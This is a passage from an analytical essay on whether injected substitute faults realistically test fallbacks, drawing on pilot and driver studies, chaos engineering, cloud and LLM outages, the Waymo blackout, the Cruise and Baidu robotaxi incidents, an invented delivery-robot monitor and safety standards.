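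The experiment also shows how little a tester can learn about rare human errors. Twenty recoveries in 20 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a failure, and each would probably require a new pilot, since the same trick is unlikely to surprise anyone twice. No airline could spare that many pilots, although a tester can kill a process 3,000 times in one night.

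A real emergency adds more than surprise. Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. In a more recent simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, pilots with stronger startle responses processed information more slowly. A staged failure without the loud or violent alerts of a real one may leave out startle as well as surprise. The pilots in the 2017 experiment reported no significant difference in anxiety between the two stalls, so a real stall might impair them more than the simulated surprise did.

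Varying the exercises can improve the fallback itself. Landman (2018) found that pilots whose training was less predictable and more varied coped better with unexpected situations. But the tester then has to keep some failures out of the training, or the variations will become familiar too.

### Taking back control of a car

Drivers of automated cars face a similar task when the car asks them to take over. Researchers usually study this in simulators, where a slow response can't hurt anyone. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) checked whether simulator results also hold on real roads by comparing 26 drivers in a simulator with 12 others in a Tesla Model S on British motorways. In both settings, a voice asked the driver to take or give up control every 30 to 45 seconds.

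The median time to take back control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. At the motorway limit of 70 miles per hour, a car covers about 46 metres in the extra 1.48 seconds. The simulator test underestimated drivers here, whereas tests with announced emergencies overestimate pilots, so a tester can't assume that people will do at least as well in a real handover as in a staged one.

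Eriksson and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the driving environment, partly because drivers perceive more risk on a real road. But the simulator drivers had to press a touchscreen button, while the Tesla drivers could use a stalk, the brake or the steering wheel. The Tesla drivers had also received extra training and had used driver-assistance systems before. Because the two groups were made up of different people, the experiment can't separate these effects.

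Eriksson and colleagues use two standards for judging a simulator. It has absolute validity if it gives the same values as the road, which this one did not. It has relative validity if differences between conditions have the same direction or relative size in both settings. Relative validity may be enough for choosing the better of two warning sounds, but deciding whether four seconds' warning is long enough requires accurate times.

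They conclude that the simulator has strong relative validity, but the analysis doesn't support this well. They matched 12 simulator drivers with the 12 road drivers by sex, age and driving experience, pooled each group's response times, sorted both lists from shortest to longest, and found a correlation of 0.97 between them. Sorting removes the information about who or what produced each time. Suppose four drivers take 3, 4, 5 and 9 seconds in a simulator, and the same four take 8, 4, 3 and 2 seconds on the road. Their order is reversed, but the sorted road times are 2, 3, 4 and 8 seconds, each one second shorter than its simulator counterpart, so the correlation is 1.

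The 0.97 therefore shows that the two sets of times had similarly shaped distributions, with many quick responses and a few very slow ones. It doesn't show that two warnings, or two groups of drivers, would rank in the same order in the simulator as on the road. The drivers experienced only two conditions in both settings: taking control and giving it up. Taking control was slower than giving it up in the simulator (medians of 4.56 and 4.20 seconds) but slightly faster on the road (3.08 and 3.18 seconds). These differences are small and could be due to chance, but they don't support the claim that the ranking carries over.

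When a fallback has a deadline, the slowest drivers matter more than the median. The longest time a driver took to resume control on the road was 15.41 seconds, during which a car at 70 miles per hour travels almost half a kilometre. Eriksson and colleagues therefore advise designers to plan for a wide range of drivers instead of the average one. Some of the slow responses may have been deliberate, though, because the drivers were told to take over only when they felt it was safe.

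Those instructions also limit how far the road results apply to real failures. The drivers got a clear request about once a minute, nothing had gone wrong with the car, and a safety driver sat beside them. A driver whose car fails after months of trouble-free use might be much slower, and one whose car fails silently gets no request at all. Practice and constant attention can make drivers faster. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2015 Google report on 272 real failures of the company's self-driving prototypes on public roads, in which professional test drivers whose job was to watch for failures took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond.

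Tests of remote operators have to stage a queue of requests as well as the individual failure, because many cars may need help at once, as they did during a power outage in San Francisco. The tester should preferably not tell the operators which shift the test will come in.

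## Evidence from failures in deployed systems

No simulator matches the real system exactly, so some companies inject failures into services while customers are using them. Netflix is the best-known example of this live form of chaos engineering. It can accept the risk because a film that fails to start harms nobody.

*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri et al., 2016) describes how Netflix's engineers design an experiment. They choose a measure of the service's health, such as how many videos start per second, and predict that it will stay normal when a certain part fails. Then they cause the failure, for example by shutting down a server, and compare the measure with its normal value or with its value for a group of users whose service they left alone. If it drops, they have found a weakness.

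Suppose engineers block a website's film recommendation program for 1% of users. The website should show these users a standard list of popular films instead. If they start as many films as a control group, the fallback worked under real traffic and with the software currently in service.

This experiment measures how often the fallback succeeds in one failure mode under real traffic, but not how common that mode is. Limiting the experiment to 1% of users also puts less load on the fallback than a full failure would. If the server behind the list of popular films can handle only 10% of users, it will pass this test but collapse when the recommendation program fails for everyone. A larger Netflix exercise avoids this problem by moving all traffic out of one Amazon data-centre region, so the remaining regions have to carry the full load.

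### What outage studies find

Shutting down a server makes it halt, and blocking a program usually produces a clear error message. Many real outages also begin with a halt or a clear error. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five systems that store and process data on many machines. They classed 48 as catastrophic because they affected all or most users. In 92% of these, the software had mishandled an error that one of its own parts explicitly reported.

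The original error was therefore usually survivable, but the code meant to handle it turned it into an outage. Some of the mistakes were trivial. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code was empty, contained a "TODO" note, or shut down far more than necessary. Yuan and colleagues estimate that simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the defects behind 58% of the catastrophic failures.

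This is good evidence for injecting plain error messages, since the fallback's real trigger was an error message. The circumstances are harder to copy because 77% of all 198 failures required more than one event, such as a restart followed by a write. Injecting a single error into a freshly started system would therefore often miss the defect.

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes outages at Microsoft's cloud service that began without a clear error. A gray failure is a partial failure that users notice but the system's monitors don't detect. For example, a network switch might drop a small share of the data passing through it. The network routes traffic around a dead switch, but it keeps using this one.

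Having many spare switches doesn't help much, because one request may need answers from many servers. In a hypothetical network, one of 20 switches is faulty, and a request sends 100 messages, each through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that at least one message crosses the faulty switch is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Disabling the switch would be a poor substitute for this fault because it would trigger rerouting, which the real fault does not.

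In another of Huang and colleagues' cases, the fallback caused more servers to fail. A storage server had almost run out of space, but because of a bug, the program that distributed the data didn't detect this. It kept sending the server more data, so the server repeatedly crashed and restarted. The system eventually removed it from service, which left the other servers with less free space, and some of them began to fail in the same way. If a tester killed one server in a half-empty system, the removal would work and the test would miss this problem.

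A tester can't use the two studies to decide how to weight clear errors against gray failures. Yuan and colleagues drew on bug reports, and developers can trace a failure more easily when it leaves an error message, so their 92% may be too high for outages in general. Huang and colleagues describe selected cases and don't give a rate.

### Backup routes for language models

Companies that build on a language model often set up a backup that sends a request to another model when the first one returns an error or takes too long. Chu and colleagues (2025) analysed outages and incidents reported by providers in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*. OpenAI's ChatGPT failed less often than Anthropic's Claude but took longer to recover. OpenAI was also better at keeping a failure in one service from affecting its others.

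The ranking may have changed since then, but isolation matters for any backup route. If both models come from the same provider, they may share login servers, networks or processors, so a test that blocks only the first model would miss a failure that affects both.

A backup route also needs a trigger, and *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a failure that did not provide one. In August 2025, a routing bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which reduced the quality of the answers. The bug affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The servers kept returning answers in the right format, so a customer's backup route that was triggered only by errors would not have activated.

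Anthropic's own quality tests didn't catch the problem either, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. A "service unavailable" message is therefore a fair substitute for an ordinary outage but not for this failure. A tester could imitate this failure by replacing a small share of the answers with a weaker model's, then measure how long the monitor takes to react.

A fallback with a clear trigger can still fail if too many units need it at once. During an outage in October 2025, Amazon's cloud service lost access to a database it used to track its physical servers. According to Amazon's public summary, the database came back after a few hours, and the program managing the servers then tried to restore contact with a huge number of them at once. The work took so long that it timed out, so the program made no progress. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart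 parts of the program. Amazon promised a new test of this recovery at scale, which suggests that its existing tests hadn't covered it adequately.

### The San Francisco blackout

Robotaxi companies have a similar problem when many cars need human help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests caused delays.

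Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that some signals had failed by noon but its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 PM, requests began to far exceed the usual number, and some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM. It doesn't explain the timing of the surge, but the sun had just set, which may have made the intersections harder to judge.

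Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which seems to confuse stops with cars. Dividing 1,593 by the 7,000 signals wouldn't give a failure rate, because some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

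More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, since 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. But a stop can still do harm even if nobody has to retrieve the car. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

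The blackout also cut power to Waymo's facilities, so the company began returning cars to the depot at about 3 PM, before the surge in requests. Waymo's phone line for emergency services became a second bottleneck. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes. Switching off a single traffic light in a test reproduces none of these effects.

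### Why one car can't reveal the queue

A fallback can work for each car individually and still fail for the fleet, as a calculation with invented rates shows. Suppose 20 remote employees are on duty and each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. A car in the blackout area drives for an average of ten minutes before it needs a confirmation.

With 800 cars in the area, requests arrive at 80 a minute, twice as fast as the employees can answer them. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It stops growing when the cars still driving send exactly 40 requests a minute, which takes 400 cars. The other 400 are waiting at intersections. If N is the number of cars, μ the number of answers per minute and T the number of minutes a car drives between requests, then whenever N is well above μT:

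waiting cars = N − μT

average wait = N/μ − T

For 800 cars, these give 800 − 40 × 10 = 400 waiting cars and a wait of 800/40 − 10 = 10 minutes.

| Cars in the blackout area | Requests per minute at the start | Cars waiting once the queue has settled | Average time until an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 or 1 | 30 seconds |
| 200 | 20 | About 10 | About 30 seconds |
| 600 | 60 | About 200 | 5 minutes |
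| 800 | 80 | About 400 | 10 minutes |

A tester who sends one car to one dark traffic signal will measure a wait of 30 seconds. Repeating the test 3,000 times will give the same result, because the employees who respond to the car's requests will be idle each time.

Even a real outage can be a misleading test. In the table, 200 cars face almost no delay, although the dark signals, requests and employees are all real. Waymo says that its confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had been effective during smaller outages. Success in a small outage provides little evidence about a large one if the fleet has since grown faster than the number of employees. Waymo doesn't say in either of its accounts which tests it ran before December, so it's unclear whether it had tested the procedure with many cars at once.

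The calculation leaves out some feedback that would make matters worse. Waiting cars block other traffic, and a crowded intersection may take longer to assess. If each answer took 45 seconds instead of 30, the employees could answer only about 27 requests a minute. About 533 of the 800 cars would then be waiting, for an average of 20 minutes.

A tester could expose this weakness without a blackout by sending recorded requests to the remote employees at 80 a minute. The company could also predict the queue by calculation if it knew its own rates, but outsiders mostly don't know them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That figure doesn't show how many were available during the blackout or how long they needed for each answer.

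Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once. He said that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. In the invented example, about 160 of the 800 cars are waiting five minutes after the surge begins, compared with almost 400 after 55 minutes, so acting early makes a large difference.

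Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as blacked out. A Waymo manager said that cars in a marked area don't need to contact remote staff at a dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue of requests, but it removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution. A test of the new procedure would have to examine how well the cars judge dark intersections on their own, and what happens when a blackout spreads faster than Waymo can mark it.

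California's regulators said after the blackout that they were looking into it. Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* that the Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo in August 2026 to expand to Sacramento and San Diego. That approval does not establish what caused the delays.

### The Cruise collision

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously harmed a pedestrian by moving again after it had stopped. A human-driven car had hit her and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it.

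The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise, which published the technical report in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software responded to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic, so the car set off again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the car's left side the whole time, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

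The car detected that it had been in a collision, selected a response and carried it out, but it misdiagnosed the type of impact. On a clear road, a tester could feed the software a false "side impact" signal and see the car pull over safely, or a false "frontal impact" signal and see it stay where it is. Both tests would pass because the tester has supplied the diagnosis that the software got wrong in the real crash. To expose the defect, a tester would have to stage the physical situation, for example with a dummy, and let the software classify the impact itself.

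Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, because a car that stays in its lane can cause another crash. In the San Francisco blackout, cars created a danger by staying where they were. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the engineering standard that defines the minimal risk condition should set minimum requirements for that condition. This could prevent developers from counting every stop as a success, but the Cruise crash suggests that the requirements would have to depend on the situation. If a person is underneath the car, the safest response is to stay still, even in the middle of the road.

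In November 2023, Cruise recalled its 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after this kind of crash. The US road safety regulator fined the company $1.5 million in 2024 for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports, not for the design of the fallback.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the start at 8:57 PM and reports minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. Police said nobody was injured.

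The term "system failure" doesn't specify what went wrong. Caixin Global says the suspected failure triggered safety stops. If so, each car's fallback worked as designed, and the harm came from so many cars stopping at once. But if the fault was in the cars' own driving software, they may instead have lost the ability to move.

Passengers' accounts don't establish what caused the robotaxi failure in Wuhan. One passenger's screen showed a fault in the driving system, but the customer service employee who answered the emergency call blamed the network, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) refers to a failure in the cloud, meaning Baidu's central computers.

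Each of these explanations calls for a different substitute fault. A tester could imitate a network failure by cutting a car's radio link. If the central computers were still connected but sent wrong instructions, cutting the link would be a poor substitute, because the lost connection would give the cars a clear sign that something was wrong. A fault in the cars' own software would require a third test. In each case, the tester would have to apply the fault to many cars at once to see its effect on the roads and on the people who answer emergency calls. One passenger said that the system cut off several emergency calls from the car and that it took more than 20 calls to reach the customer service line, 凤凰网科技 reports.

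The authorities acted without publishing the cause of the outage. According to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), they stopped issuing new permits for self-driving vehicles and suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan during the investigation. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that the authorities had resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide safety review. By early August, customers could order Apollo Go cars again in parts of Wuhan.

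A Wuhan transport official promised in April that the city would publish its findings. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go still hadn't disclosed what caused the stoppage or what it had fixed. Until someone discloses this, other companies can't turn the incident into a realistic test.

### Successes that leave no record

Incident records count the faults that a fallback missed but usually not the ones it handled, because successes are seldom reported. Estimating coverage requires both counts. Suppose a company's records contain ten cases in which a fallback failed. Its coverage was 90% if it had to act 100 times, but 99.99% if it had to act 100,000 times.

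Waymo's 7,000 crossings at dark signals are a rare published count of successes, but the count doesn't show how often the fallback worked, because many of the cars may have crossed without asking for help. Axios reports that seven companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often the assistants intervene. Regulators could ask for this figure and the distribution of waiting times, so that outsiders could do the queue calculation with real rates.

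Failures that cause visible harm are also more likely to be recorded. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine attracts attention at once, but one that fails to detect an obstacle on an empty road and happens not to hit it may leave no trace, even though a monitor should have caught the mistake. Outage studies also can't include failures that nobody has traced. Anthropic's routing bug, for example, spread for weeks before engineers understood it.

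An incident is even weaker evidence about whether a better substitute would have prevented it. Engineers can reconstruct the event and run it on the old software. If a dummy in the pedestrian's position makes the old Cruise software pull over every time, the reconstruction can detect the defect. But preventing the crash would also have required someone to think of that scenario beforehand and the company to act on the result. Similarly, before a citywide blackout, a tester would have had to choose to test remote staff with 80 requests a minute over countless other possible tests, even if that choice seems obvious afterward.

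## How testers check and justify a substitute fault

Testers who reconstruct a crash can compare a substitute fault with only one real event. A company that has recorded many failures of its own system can run more systematic checks, and each check can reveal a different kind of mismatch between the substitute and the real failures.

In an invented example, a delivery robot uses a neural network to turn camera images into a list of obstacles ten times a second. A monitor compares each list with readings from a distance sensor mounted beside the camera. If the sensor detects something close ahead that is missing from five lists in a row, the monitor stops the robot. To test this fallback, the tester intercepts the lists and deletes the nearest obstacle from each one for three seconds.

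The company also has full recordings of 60 occasions when the network missed an obstacle in the robot's path. Before anyone designs a test, the company picks 20 of these recordings at random and withholds them. The tester works with the other 40.

### Confirming that the fault took effect

The tester first checks the logs to see whether each injection changed anything. Of 1,000 injections, 400 did nothing because the list was already empty. In 594 of the other 600 (99%), the fallback stopped the robot in time. Counting the 400 ineffective injections as successes would lower the apparent miss rate from 1% to 0.6%.

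Sometimes a fault can't take effect. Skoglund and colleagues held single bits of an AI model's inputs at 0 or 1 in a battery experiment. The inputs were voltage, current and temperature, each stored as a 64-bit number between 0 and 1. Bits 3 to 10 of these numbers were already 1 throughout the data, so 24 of the 186 stuck-at-1 faults changed nothing (eight of the 62 tested bits, in each of three inputs). Holding bit 11 of the voltage at 1 did have a noticeable effect, but only after the battery had dropped below about 44% charge. A tester who ended the run earlier would have called this fault harmless.

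Activation records, such as those EAST keeps for robot arms, show that the substitute fault happened, but not whether it resembles a real one.

### Comparing the signals with recorded failures

Next, the tester compares what the monitor receives during an injected fault with what it received in the 40 recordings. In the injected fault, the obstacle disappears from the list and does not return, which matches only 23 of the recordings. In another 15, the obstacle returns to the list for a message or two before disappearing again, and each return resets the monitor's count of five. In the last two, the distance sensor detected nothing either.

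The tester copies the flicker patterns into the injector and repeats the test. The fallback now stops the robot in time in only 70% of runs. The engineers change the monitor's rule from five mismatches in a row to five in any eight messages. This raises the success rate for flickering obstacles to 97% and leaves the rate for steady misses at 99%.

The comparison covers only signals that the robot records. If the robot doesn't log processor load, a real fault that also slows down the stop program will look the same as an injected fault that doesn't. The choice of recordings can also be misleading. If the robot saved its data only when the monitor stopped it, the recordings would leave out every failure that the monitor missed. The company therefore has to find its 60 cases another way, such as having staff review randomly chosen drives.

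### Injecting nearer the cause

Photographs show that in the two odd recordings, mud covered the window shared by the camera and distance sensor. Editing the obstacle list can't reproduce this because it leaves the sensor's view clear. The tester therefore smears mud on the window, puts a soft dummy in the robot's path, and lets the network and sensor make their own errors. The network misses the dummy in 50 trials, and the fallback stops the robot in only 20 of them (40%).

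The drop from 99% to 40% shows that editing the list leaves out something the fallback depends on. The figure for mud in real use could differ from 40%, since the tester chose how much mud to apply and where. A result that stayed at 99% would have supported list editing as a substitute for mud, but not for glare or gaps in the network's training data. The neutron-beam experiments apply the same check to bit flips.

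### Replaying failures that the designers haven't seen

Once the design is final, the tester unlocks the remaining 20 recordings of real failures and feeds them to the new monitor, which triggers in time in all 20. If the true coverage is c, the probability of this result is c²⁰, which falls to 5% when c is 0.861. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that coverage is at least about 86%. At the same confidence, claiming at least 95% coverage would take 59 recordings without a miss, and claiming at least 99% would take 299. A single miss among the 20 would lower the limit to about 78%.

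The result is also poor evidence about rare weaknesses. If mud causes 5% of the network's misses, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 recordings involves mud.

Replay can't test the whole fallback. If the new monitor brakes earlier than the robot did in the recording, the robot ends up in a different place, and the recorded images no longer match what it would see. Replay shows when the monitor triggers, but the tester has to establish separately that the robot can stop from that point.

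Each recording also works as an independent check only once. If the monitor had missed one and the engineers had adjusted the monitor in response, a later pass on that recording would prove little. Retraining the network makes the recordings less useful, since they can't include its new mistakes.

### Taking faults from production data

A tester can build faults from records of normal operation instead of inventing a fault and correcting it afterwards. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool called Phoebe that does this. A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. If the call fails, the operating system returns an error code. Linux has more than 300 system calls and over 100 error codes, and some combinations never happen in practice.

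Phoebe watches a running program and records every 15 seconds which calls fail, with which code, and how often. For each combination that occurs, it creates a fault to inject. Three rules, here with the settings from the experiments, determine the rate:

- If the error affects less than 5% of calls, Phoebe injects it into 5% of them, so that it happens often enough to study.
- If the error is more common and its rate fluctuates, Phoebe uses the highest rate it observed, leaving out the top 5% of readings.
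- If the error is more common and its rate is steady, Phoebe uses 1.2 times that highest rate.

It then replaces the results of successful calls with the chosen error code and checks whether the program still does its job. Monitoring the programs increased their running time and resource use by at most 8%.

The researchers tried Phoebe on HedWig, an email server, and TTorrent, a program that downloads files. For comparison, they also injected random error codes into half of the calls. The random codes produced both false reassurance and false alarms. They did no visible harm in a HedWig call that coordinates parallel tasks, although either of the two codes seen in normal operation could crash the server there. In one TTorrent call, random codes stalled every download, but Phoebe injected the code seen in normal operation about 29,200 times with no effect. The two methods differed in error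 rates as well as codes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of realistic codes. Four of Phoebe's 13 faults for HedWig never took effect because the server seldom made the calls they targeted.

Phoebe injects faults with realistic system calls and error codes, but often at unrealistic rates. One of the errors that crashed HedWig normally affects no more than about 0.007% of calls, so the injected rate of 5% was about 700 times as high. Zhang and colleagues deliberately raise the rates to see how a program copes when errors become more frequent. A crash under these conditions reveals a possible weakness but doesn't show that the server would crash in normal use.

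A substitute fault with the right call and error code may still be a poor match if it is injected in the wrong place. TTorrent encountered 186 real "connection reset" errors while reading data, and none of its 369 normal runs crashed. When Phoebe injected the same error into 5% of read calls, every run crashed. The higher error rate may be the reason. But programs use the same call to read from a network connection and from a file on disk, and Phoebe's listed conditions for injection don't distinguish between the two. Phoebe may therefore have injected the error while TTorrent was reading a file, when a real connection reset couldn't occur.

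Production data also can't supply errors that haven't happened yet, and Phoebe doesn't detect calls that return wrong data without an error code.

For the robot, the 40 recordings provide the shares needed to weight the test results.

| How the network misses the obstacle | Share of recordings | Handled with the old rule | Handled with the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle disappears and stays away | 57.5% | 99% | 99% |
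| Obstacle flickers | 37.5% | 70% | 97% |
| Mud blocks both sensors | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Weighted average | | 85.2% | 95.3% |

The first test suggested a coverage of 99%, although the old rule's coverage was closer to 85%. The new figure of 95.3% is also uncertain, because two cases of mud in 40 recordings are compatible with a true share of 0.6% to 17%. That range alone would put coverage between about 98% and 88%. If the recordings come from a dry summer, they will understate the share of mud in winter.

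### Checking whether real failures rank designs the same way

A company that only wants to choose between designs can check whether they rank in the same order under injected faults as under real ones. Here, the tester compares three rules for stopping the robot.

| The monitor stops the robot after | Injected steady misses | Injected faults of all three kinds, weighted | The 20 locked recordings |
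|---|---|---|---|
| Three mismatches in a row | 99.7% | 92.3% | 18 of 20 |
| Five mismatches in a row | 99.0% | 85.2% | 17 of 20 |
| Five mismatches in any eight messages | 99.0% | 95.3% | 20 of 20 |

The first rule does best when tested on steady misses alone, because it reacts soonest. The weighted mix puts the third rule first and ranks the rules in the same order as the recordings. This agreement supports using the mix to choose between similar rules.

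The support is weak, though. Two unrelated rankings of three designs would match by chance one time in six. The first and third rules also differ on only two recordings, and if the rules were equally good, the same one would do better on both recordings half the time. With six such recordings, the probability of one rule doing better on all of them would fall to about 3%. The company settles on the third rule before unlocking the 20 recordings, because they would no longer be an independent test of the winner if they had been used to pick it.

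### What the standards and regulators ask for

The standards and rules for road vehicles mostly call for developers to test how a system responds to faults. They seem to leave it to the developer to show that the faults are realistic.

The ISO 26262 standard covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Abboush and colleagues write that it recommends fault injection when engineers integrate and test the system. The standard also lists typical sensor failures. A table that Skoglund and colleagues adapted from it calls for tests based on field experience for one of three safety mechanisms. Both teams present their experiments as consistent with ISO 26262, but neither compares its injected faults with failures in the field. In practice, developers appear to treat a list of plausible faults as sufficient.

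ISO 21448 covers unsafe behaviour that occurs without a malfunction. The cause may be a sensor or algorithm limitation, or a gap in the specification, that becomes dangerous under certain "triggering conditions", such as low sun. A tester would recreate those conditions instead of breaking a part, so the scene has to be representative.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI in road vehicles. Skoglund and colleagues explain that it covers the AI model, while ISO 26262 still covers the ordinary software around the model, including a monitor that doesn't use AI. They say that developers who use synthetic data must validate the process that generates it and compare the results with real data. This is close to requiring representativeness, but it applies to the data used to train and test the model, not to the faults used to test its monitor.

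UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for individual tests. If a safety case claims 95% coverage based on injected faults, the argument depends on how closely those faults resemble real ones, and an assessor can ask for evidence that they do. A developer who claims only to have tested the fallback against certain faults doesn't need that evidence, but the narrower claim gives the safety case much less support.

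The United Nations adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must "meet strict credibility criteria". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The amendment also covered how manufacturers describe the system's response to failures, including its fallback.

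A credible simulator doesn't make an injected fault credible. A simulator might predict the delivery robot's stopping distance to the centimetre, while the tester injects only steady misses and never discovers the problem with flickering. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a page by the testing software company Foretellix, quotes the regulation's requirement to show that the scenarios cover normal, critical and failure situations. The methods for finding these scenarios must include data-driven ones, which may encourage manufacturers to use recorded failures. But covering failure situations is a weaker requirement than showing that the injected faults match real ones.

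Post-deployment rules may do more to help testers check whether substitute faults represent real failures. UN News reports that manufacturers must continuously monitor their vehicles' performance and equip them to store safety-relevant data. Those records could provide real failures to compare with the substitutes.

It is still unclear how strictly authorities will apply the rules. The official guidance on interpreting them is a draft that the UN forum may adopt in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country that signed the underlying agreement decides whether to adopt all or part of the global technical regulation.

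### A battery test that follows the standards

Injecting a recognised fault doesn't show that the fault is realistic, as Skoglund and colleagues' battery experiment illustrates. They chose stuck bits partly because research papers often use them and partly because ISO 26262 lists signals stuck within the valid range among sensor failures. But the standard describes a different fault, because a stuck sensor repeats one reading, while a stuck bit lets the rest of the number change.

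Skoglund and colleagues tested ten of the bits that set a number's order of magnitude. For a value between 0.25 and 1, only one of those ten changes anything when it sticks at 1, and it always raises the value to 1 or more. The model's inputs normally stay between 0 and 1, so a monitor with a simple range check would catch almost all of these faults but miss a sensor stuck at a plausible value.

The size of an input error was also a poor guide to its effect on the model's predictions. Stuck-at-0 faults distorted the temperature data more than the other two inputs, but changed the predictions least when they affected temperature. A tester who ranked the faults by how much they distorted the data would have put them in the wrong order.

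The experiment supports Skoglund and colleagues' conclusion that the model's estimates can go badly wrong when a bit sticks, but it can't show that the battery would be safe. They identify an underestimated charge as the most dangerous error, but they measured only the size of the errors, not their direction. They also tested the AI model without its monitor and left evaluating the monitor to future work. That work could start by using recordings of real sensor failures to check whether the monitor detects a reading that has stopped changing.

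### How much realism a test needs

Developers can object that full realism is unattainable and that approaching it is expensive. Nobody can list every way a neural network might fail. A computer can edit 600 obstacle lists overnight, while 50 trials with mud need a physical robot, a test yard and several people. Also, a company with enough real failures to validate its substitute faults would have little need for them.

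The circularity is less serious than it looks, because testers need far fewer examples to learn what failures look like than to measure coverage. A kind of failure that makes up 14% of failures has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 20 recordings. The chance of missing one as common as the robot's flickering obstacles is less than one in 10,000. So even a small collection of real failures can show that a substitute is badly wrong.

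How closely substitute faults must match real ones depends on whether the company wants to find defects, rank designs or estimate a probability. A test with any amount of mud that blocks both sensors is enough to show that they share a weak point, and the engineers can give the distance sensor its own window without knowing how often mud occurs. The tester needs realistic flicker patterns to choose between the stopping rules. Only the claim of 95.3% coverage also requires accurate shares for the different faults, and the company has just 40 recordings from which to estimate them.

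If the company can't afford more evidence, it can make the weaker claim that, at 95% confidence, the fallback handles at least 86% of misses like those the company has recorded. That may be enough for a light robot moving at walking pace. If the robot is acceptably safe only with 99% coverage, 86% isn't enough, however expensive realistic tests are. The company would then have to collect hundreds of real failures or rely less on the fallback, for example by making the robot slower.
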